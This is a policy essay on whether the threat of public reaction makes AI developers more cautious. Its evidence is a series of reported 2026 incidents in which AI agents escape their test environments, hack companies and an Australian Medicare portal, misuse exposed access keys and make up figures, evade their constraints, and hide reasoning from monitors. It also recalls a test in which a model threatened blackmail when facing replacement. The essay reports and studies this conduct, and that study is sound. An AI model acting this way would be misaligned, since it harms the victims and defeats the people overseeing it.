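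Anthropic's dates are more useful. The company disclosed a training delay to investors on 26 October, and Amodei announced a delay on 30 November. Tech Trenches treats these as the same delay, which is probably right. If so, the election result and the 19 November protest outside Anthropic's headquarters came too late to have caused it, though anger during the campaign still could have.

An even earlier case counts against public reaction as the main cause. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That delay was longer than the one in November, and it began before the public had heard about any of the summer's break-ins. Amodei was defending his company, and Anthropic may also have needed the time for other things. But if the account is right, Anthropic was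 willing to wait when there was no scandal to react to.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, while Google and Meta reported no such pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts commentary. Google said the last of these models ranked first on an index of coding agents.

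Google's conduct fits poorly with the idea that companies with more to lose are more careful. It has a huge existing business, and its model broke into as many companies as Anthropic's did. But its publicity was milder than that of the Hugging Face attack, which was the first of its kind, whereas Google's disclosure was the fourth in two months. The disclosure also concerned a break-in four months old, so Google may already have fixed whatever needed fixing.

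Almost every explanation fits this split. OpenAI had the most serious escapes, which supports direct security risk as the cause. But OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on AI for nearly all their income, employ many researchers who worry about safety, and were selling shares or preparing to. Anthropic listed in November, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its own listing until 2027, Bloomberg reports. With four companies and at least as many differences between them, the comparison can't isolate a cause.

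The share-sale explanation does not easily account for OpenAI calling off GPT-6.1, because a company raising money wants a strong new product. OpenAI might have reasoned that releasing a badly behaved model would hurt the fundraising more than releasing no model, but that would still be fear of a public reaction, in this case from investors.

According to the earlier argument, a developer worried about its reputation should take more care with public products than with models that only its staff use. In 2026 OpenAI did nearly the reverse. It stopped training, which no customer could see, in August and again in September, and released Astra in between. Anthropic delayed a training run while its newest products went on sale.

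This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that companies acted out of fear of public reaction. The summer's break-ins happened in testing and the September escape in training. A company that cared only about headlines would also have concentrated on those stages, because the next headline was most likely to come from there. The earlier argument assumed that a model inside the company was hidden from the public, and after July that was no longer true.

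Cost also explains the pattern, because existing models earn revenue now while a training run earns nothing until it is finished. Stopping the run is therefore the cheaper way to be careful, or to look careful. At the earlier example's rate of $20 million per week of waiting, an eleven-day pause would cost about $31 million. Cutting the chance of an incident by just over two percentage points would save enough to cover that, even with the modest reaction assumed in the example.

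Anthropic's limit on its own employees' use of a model is harder to explain by concern for reputation, because nobody outside would have known if the company had skipped it. OpenAI likewise says it now monitors all internal use in which models can operate tools. If these accounts are accurate, they are some of the best evidence that the companies care about more than publicity. However, the public learned about both measures because the companies chose to announce them.

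### Why security and reputation are hard to separate

An incident changes a developer's estimate of the danger as well as its estimate of the reaction. Suppose the developer in the earlier example watches its agents break into another company. It raises its estimate of the chance of an incident from 10% to 40% if it ships immediately, and from 4% to 10% if it waits, but expects the same public reaction as before. Waiting now saves 0.30 × 0.3 × $5 billion, or $450 million, and still costs $200 million, so the developer waits.

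This developer would have carried on after the break-in if the public reaction had done it no harm, and without the break-in the reaction would have been too small to make it wait. Both causes were necessary. The same may be true of OpenAI's pauses, in which case the question of whether security or reputation was the "real" reason has no answer.

Something similar is true of staff pressure. KTVU reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 over concerns its researchers had raised, and more than a thousand people in the industry had already signed the July letter asking for ways to slow down. But researchers raise concerns because of test results, and managers listen partly because a researcher who resigns can go to a newspaper.

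*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a gentler way for staff to influence companies. Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims, without giving figures, that after a few had done so, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This pressure doesn't depend on an incident, and it rewards the careful company directly, which public anger seldom does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi liked the idea but suspected that some candidates praise whatever practice they think will get them hired.

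Outside evaluators may also have changed what developers could expect. Anthropic has let staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company, and in October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. A developer with outsiders working inside it has to assume that somebody will notice an escape during training. That makes a reaction more credible for the incidents that used to be easiest to miss. thezvi thinks the companies have not quite given evaluators the "employee-like" access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

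There is less evidence that fear of liability drove the pauses. None of the companies named lawsuits as a reason for pausing, but their lawyers probably wouldn't have let them. The more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified could all, in principle, bring claims. Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect them from such claims. An executive whose main fear was liability would be unlikely to argue for that in public.

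### The six-week delay and the charge of self-interest

Amodei wrote that Anthropic undertook the November delay "proactively," not in response to an incident or a credible worry that one had occurred. In the same paragraph, he wrote that the company's alignment and security fell short of the standard it wanted for its next models. That shortfall was behind the delay, and no one has reported a break-in.

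His statement does not rule out deterrence. A company that delayed a model for fear of a future backlash could truthfully say that no incident had prompted the delay. By November, Anthropic could have feared a backlash without a new incident, because its own models had broken into three organisations and it had watched OpenAI deal with the consequences of a larger attack.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether the delay was real. One, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be so blatant that somebody would blow the whistle. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, since the company said so in its prospectus. But nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new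 one.

RogerDearnaley, a third reader, noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic to its own safety problems that autumn, and he thought Chinese developers were falling behind. If he is right, Anthropic had less to lose by waiting because its closest rival was also delayed. The condition for holding a model back depends on how much a developer loses by waiting, so Anthropic might have delayed a model in November that it would have rushed out in July, even if its fear of public reaction had not changed. Google's steady run of releases counts against this explanation, since a delay that loses Anthropic no ground to OpenAI may still lose it ground to Google.

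Besides the delay, Anthropic announced that it was moving dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones. Amodei presented these steps as experiments that the company might change, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company checks the 14-day wait, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

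Critics also say that such proposals benefit the companies making them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let the leaders shut out competitors. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests and a resident evaluator, while a smaller laboratory trying to catch up has to pay the same overhead out of far less.

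In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants to shape the rules to its own advantage. His proposed law would cover only companies at the frontier, so it would never apply to most start-ups. A compulsory wait before using a new model for research would also hurt the leading company most, because its competitors could use the time to catch up. Those are decent replies, but they don't help a laboratory that has just reached the frontier and isn't yet rich.

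The better evidence for the critics is a draft bill. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been promoting it in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. None of the 2026 break-ins seems to have come close to that. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, including those on reporting incidents. Anthropic said two days later that it would change that part, and by the end of November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law.

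This matters because the threat of regulation deters only companies that would lose by it. If a new safety law cost every frontier developer $300 million a year, Anthropic would lose less than half a percent of its annualised revenue and gain some protection from challengers. It might welcome such a law. In that case, the prospect of public anger leading to legislation would give it no reason to hold back a model, and it might even benefit from a moderately alarming incident at another company.

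Safety campaigners have the opposite complaint. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, called Dario's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take an agreement with China and many years of slower progress, far longer than six weeks. They want developers to pause AI research as soon as possible.

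### Two earlier forecasts

People worried about AI had argued for years about whether incidents like those of 2026 would change anything. In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. He was responding to people who hoped that a serious but survivable AI accident would make governments take the danger seriously.

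Soares pointed out that covid killed millions of people and countries still failed to agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists deliberately make germs more dangerous in order to study them. He thought restricting AI would be much harder because AI, unlike gain-of-function research, had a large industry behind it.

He was mostly right about governments in 2026. The United States produced some inquiries, a symbolic bill, a directive and an unenforceable accord. The hotline with China is more than a pessimist might have expected, but it is for reporting incidents and doesn't prevent them. Still, the Hugging Face attack was a very small warning compared with a pandemic, and the new Congress had not yet sat, so 2026 gives little idea of how governments would respond to an AI disaster that killed people.

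Soares was writing mainly about governments, and the companies did more. OpenAI took its training offline and kept it offline, although no law required it to. An incident caused this lasting change in how a leading developer works. Whether it changes "the picture" depends on the standard. OpenAI still released a more capable model two months after the September pause, and by Lifland's standard the industry had barely slowed down.

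Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, asked a narrower question in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024). He imagined a company whose AI systems did most of its intellectual work and which caught one of them trying to escape. He was not sure even this would persuade the company to stop using the model. Others at the company could dismiss a single attempt as a fluke, and stopping would mean giving up a very valuable system while rivals continued.

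Events in 2026 went somewhat better than Shlegeris feared. OpenAI caught its agents outside their closed systems and slowed down. In September it stopped using its most capable models internally, which is close to what he had doubted a developer would do. But the pause lasted at most eleven days, and customers could still use the models already on sale.

The companies also had the benign explanations he expected. Business Standard reports that OpenAI had been running the agents in the Hugging Face test without their usual safety restrictions. Meta blamed a misconfigured test. These explanations may well be correct, but they also allowed each company to treat its incident as a problem with the test environment that it could fix and move on from, when the model itself might have been part of the problem.

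Stopping was probably easier in the 2026 incidents than in his scenario because AI systems were not yet doing most of the work at OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies could switch them off for a week or two while people kept working. But AI's share of the work is growing. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The more of its research a company hands over to its models, the more work it will lose in an eleven-day pause.

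## When expected reaction produces concealment or less caution

A developer can avoid a public reaction by pausing work, which is expensive, or try to prevent one while leaving the model unchanged.

The developer in the earlier example expects to lose $150 million if it ships now (a 10% chance of an incident × a 30% chance of a reaction × $5 billion). Ten weeks of testing would cut that expected loss by $90 million but cost $200 million. Suppose the developer could instead spend $10 million on keeping incidents quiet, through stricter rules on what staff may say and slower, vaguer notices. If this lowered the chance of a reaction from 30% to 10%, it would cut the expected loss by $100 million, more than testing would, at a twentieth of the cost. Secrecy would also make testing less worthwhile, because at a 10% chance of a reaction the ten weeks would cut the expected loss by only $30 million.

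A harsher public reaction can make this worse. If the reaction would cost $15 billion, a developer that couldn't hide incidents would delay deployment, but one that could hide them would have four options.

| Option | Expected loss from a reaction | Cost of testing and secrecy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now, hide nothing | $450 million | None | $450 million |
| Wait ten weeks, hide nothing | $180 million | $200 million | $380 million |
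| Ship now, hide incidents | $150 million | $10 million | $160 million |
| Wait ten weeks, hide incidents | $60 million | $210 million | $270 million |

The threat of public reaction leads the developer to hide incidents instead of taking more care to avoid them. Hiding remains in the developer's interest unless people react more severely to an incident they discover late than to one the developer admitted. With these invented numbers, the reaction to late discovery would have to be nearly three times as severe.

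### Late disclosure

Google's handling of Gemini's break-ins at three companies in May looks the most like concealment. Irregular, the Israeli firm that ran the cybersecurity test in which they happened, told the affected AI developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed their incidents by 5 August. Google did not confirm the break-ins until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

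Google said the incident didn't warrant a public announcement because the break-ins had done the companies no harm and Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real system, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google had told the three companies, and a spokesperson said it had also notified the authorities, Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports. Google's explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, but a model stopping itself reflects well on its maker, and Google still chose not to publicise it. It may have expected the headlines to focus on the hacking.

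Silence about an incident lowers the probability of a public reaction, which is part of the condition for deterrence. Silence seems to have worked for Google, given how mild the publicity was.

OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia is harder to judge. Staff had asked one of its agents to research medical spending, and the agent hacked into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

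| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
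| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, rate its impact "low" and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The minister's team tells the prime minister's office |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, talks to reporters about it in New York |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) counts the time from the break-in to the email. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. That part of the delay was due to poor monitoring, not concealment, although a developer that doesn't monitor its agents also has fewer incidents to disclose. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told the agency.

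Australia's own systems had missed the break-in, so OpenAI could probably have kept it secret for good. Instead it sent an email describing the flaw and offering to brief the agency's security staff, which a company intent on concealment would not have done.

The agency wasn't eager for publicity either. On 18 September its head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A briefing for the minister the same day noted how much coverage AI security incidents were getting. The victim of a break-in by an agent has its own reputation to protect, so it and the developer may both prefer silence.

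When the story came out, the delay became a large part of it. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken until 10 September to notify anyone, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a task force, and OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), five days after his remarks. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise again to a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

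That was a strong reaction to a break-in that the agency had rated as low impact and in which OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records. The delay probably made the reaction worse. If so, any developer that hides an incident risks a harsher reaction. Australians' attachment to Medicare also contributed, as did the sense that this may have been the first time an AI agent had hacked a government website. Nobody can say how much the delay added to the damage.

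### Whether the public punishes openness

A developer that publishes its own failures may lose public trust. In May 2025 Anthropic released a 120-page safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, staff placed the model in a fictional company, where emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. When staff prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to reveal the affair. In another test, the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct, and in response people on social media said they trusted Claude and Anthropic less.

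In the Fortune article *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) thought it likely that this backlash would make other companies less forthcoming. Her examples don't establish this, because both came before the headlines about blackmail. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April, and Google published a thin report for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out. The companies evidently had other reasons to publish little.

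The worry is still sound in theory because public reaction can make waiting more costly. Developers spend most of the wait testing, and testing produces the embarrassing findings. If ten weeks of tests led to headlines that cost the developer in the example $50 million, waiting would cost $250 million instead of $200 million. A developer that skipped the tests would avoid both the delay and the headlines.

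Events in 2026 mostly suggest that fear of headlines has not silenced the leading companies. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six unflattering reports on its own models. In one, a model couldn't find some earnings figures, tried access keys that other people had left exposed, and made the figures up when that failed. In another, an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work so as to "disregard its normal constraints", which OpenAI saw 27 times, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Nobody outside the company seems to have known about these incidents before.

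However, outsiders had just exposed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, and this was at least part of the reason for its openness. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for doing so.

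The rules also give OpenAI leeway over when to publish. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that affect outsiders go on the slow track, which would explain why the Medicare break-in was missing from the six reports that OpenAI published six days after its email to Australia. The delay has a security purpose, since publishing a flaw before the victim has fixed it invites other attackers. But incidents with outside victims are also the most likely to cause a reaction, and they may take the longest to appear.

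Anthropic is a better test of whether openness does a company much harm. In October it disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website because the practice form it was supposed to fill in had failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House responded by telling all AI developers to disclose incidents immediately. Anthropic got some awkward headlines, but the new demand also applied to its more secretive rivals.

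### What mandatory reporting would change

A legal duty to report could take the decision about disclosure away from the developer. Several governments have written one, with different deadlines.

| Rule | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
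| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect in January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
| Federal bill by Congressman Nathaniel Moran | Seven days | Proposed |

The state deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the definition. In California, a loss of control must result in death or bodily injury to count, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, reports that state officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet this threshold. The Medicare and Gemini break-ins injured nobody either, so they presumably wouldn't have counted. New York's definition of a loss of control has the same requirement. Moran's bill is broader and would cover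 a model that merely tries to evade human oversight, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

A duty to report also doesn't necessarily inform the public. New York's reports will be exempt from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A company that doesn't fear headlines may report more candidly. But a confidential report raises only the chance that officials will react, because customers, journalists and recruits learn nothing from it.

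The fines are small compared with what a developer can save by hiding an incident. In the example, a developer expects to lose $1.5 billion if it admits an incident and $500 million if it hides one, so hiding it saves an expected $1 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Illinois's rises to $3 million for repeat violations, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

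The duty to report may still discourage concealment in other ways. California bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks and lets those employees sue, so a manager who wants to hide an incident has to trust everyone who knows about it. Concealment would also be more damaging if discovered, because it would break the law. Reporting rules only help with incidents the developer has noticed, so GovAI also wants independent investigations. The EU doesn't require such investigations, though OpenAI did notify European authorities about the Hugging Face attack.

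### Keeping strong models inside

A developer can also avoid a public reaction without hiding any particular incident, by keeping its strongest models for internal use. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to use such models only internally or stop training new ones.

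*AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) gives the fullest summary of their reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by going around their own safety limits. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. According to Axios' sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a cover story for the people checking it. Some employees thought these problems were fixable. CNR's *模型太强而不敢发布* (2026) notes that readers in China instead thought AI companies were boasting about their products again.

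Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's answer is more interesting because it rejects the idea that a model is safe as long as it isn't released. An internal model without the safeguards of a public product can still escape, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal.

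In the condition for deterrence, internal use mainly changes the chance that an incident draws a reaction. Suppose a developer uses its model only internally, the chance of an incident stays at 10%, and outsiders hear about only one in five of the incidents they would have heard about after a public release. The chance that an incident draws a reaction falls from 30% to 6%, and the expected loss falls from $150 million to $30 million, although the model is as dangerous as before. Holding back a release can therefore look cautious to the public while mostly moving the risk out of public view.

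This doesn't prove that developers keep models internal for that reason. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell. That is plausible, and Anthropic didn't have to mention the model. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought AI companies in general were delaying releases and fitting overly aggressive filters to placate regulators, while their newest models helped to build the next ones.

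*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project blog AI Futures Notes, argues that this gap between internal and public models could be more dangerous than early release. It focuses on AI systems that could seize power. If a company uses a model with bad goals to build a stronger successor, the model can pass those goals on before the public sees either one. Checking the successor just before release would be too late, because it might be able to fake good behaviour or escape. Outsiders would also have had no chance to study the models, and whoever controlled them would have an advantage over everyone else.

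The author tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use, but takes several objections seriously. Public models can help people build weapons, and rivals can use them to speed up their own research, which the author considers possibly the biggest drawback. A delayed release might also be a first step toward slowing internal work. The author concedes that, for the next few months, holding back a model that could help terrorists probably does reduce the danger.

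The post also warns that making companies liable for harm could delay public release without affecting internal use, because internal use "doesn't cause direct harm". The post predates the summer's disclosures. Agents running inside OpenAI harmed outsiders, and its internal work drew reactions including a Senate inquiry and a rebuke from a head of government. The argument still holds in a weaker form, since outsiders learned of the Medicare break-in three months late and only because OpenAI told them.

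Existing laws both encourage and discourage keeping models internal. California requires developers to publish a safety report before releasing a new model, which makes release more burdensome than internal use. But it also requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from the worried employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. If Congress does question those employees, keeping a model internal will protect a company less from scrutiny.

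### Reactions that punish caution

Sometimes the public objects to a safeguard or a withdrawal. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were furious, and some who had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner described losing it as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o to replace a confusing menu of models with a single one, and didn't present this as a safety measure. But GPT-4o was known to flatter people. OpenAI had undone an update in April 2025 because it made the model too eager to agree with users, and it described GPT-5 as less prone to this. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT running on GPT-4o had encouraged him. So users' anger kept a riskier model on sale, and OpenAI didn't retire it from ChatGPT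 until February 2026.

The anger made withdrawal less attractive, which counts against caution in the condition, as the drawbacks of waiting do. Anger over withdrawal is also more reliable than anger over harm, because people who lose a chatbot they use every day know it at once and can complain together, while people it might harm next month don't yet know they will be affected.

Business customers also push developers toward less caution when safeguards get in their way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September 2026 update to its Fable and Mythos models was partly meant to address criticism that they refused too many requests. Fixing that isn't necessarily reckless, because blocking harmless work protects nobody. But customers notice wrong refusals far more often than correct ones, so their complaints push developers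 toward weaker filters.

Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of citizens.

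This too penalized caution, and other developers could easily see it. Unlike most public anger over an incident, the threat was aimed at one company, and an official with the power to carry it out did so quickly. The company's caution also added very little safety, since a rival took the contract. Anthropic's sales nevertheless kept growing quickly, so a company with enough other customers can survive such a punishment. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might have given in.

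The June export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably weren't a continuation of the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Officials later restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over similar abilities, as Fortune reported. OpenAI was on better terms with the Pentagon, so the government seems to have been worried about what the models could do. This is only indirect evidence of the department's grounds, and an administration already at odds with Anthropic could have had more than one motive.

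If officials may switch off a model because of its dangerous abilities, releasing it is less profitable, so a developer gives up less by waiting. But restrictions that ignore safeguards fall on careful and careless developers alike, and give both a reason to understate what their models can do. That summer, investors complained about unpredictable decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Fixed tests would be more predictable, but the start-up founder Siméon Campos warned in the same article that companies could game them.

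### Reactions aimed at the wrong risk

A public that wants caution can still demand it over the wrong things. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced embarrassing and historically absurd pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour, and Google stopped it from drawing people within days of the outcry. A year later, Google released the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report, which covered, among other things, whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Critics complained, but Google still took weeks to publish the report.

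Coverage of Claude Opus 4 had the same slant. The headlines were about blackmail in a fictional office, although Anthropic had launched the model under stricter protections than any of its predecessors because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

Offensive chatbot output gets attention because anyone can understand it, a reporter can often reproduce it in minutes, and a screenshot shows which company's chatbot produced it. But when a chatbot helps with a weapon or a cyberattack, the victims may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model.

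Seeing how this affects a developer's choices requires working out the condition separately for each kind of incident. Suppose a developer has ten weeks of testing to allocate and faces the following invented figures.

| | Offensive output | Help with a major cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident without the testing | 20% | 1% |
| Chance after the testing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that outsiders trace it and react | 60% | 20% |
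| Cost of the reaction to the developer | $500 million | $15 billion |
| Expected saving for the developer | $45 million | $15 million |

The developer spends its ten weeks testing for offensive output. If the cyberattack would cost its victims $50 billion, testing for cyberattacks instead would have saved them an expected $250 million. The developer's choice is distorted because a public reaction is more likely after offensive output than after a cyberattack, and a larger reaction to offensive output would widen the difference in what the two kinds of testing save the developer. If investigators could trace 60% of such attacks to the model behind them, the two kinds of testing would be worth the same to the developer.
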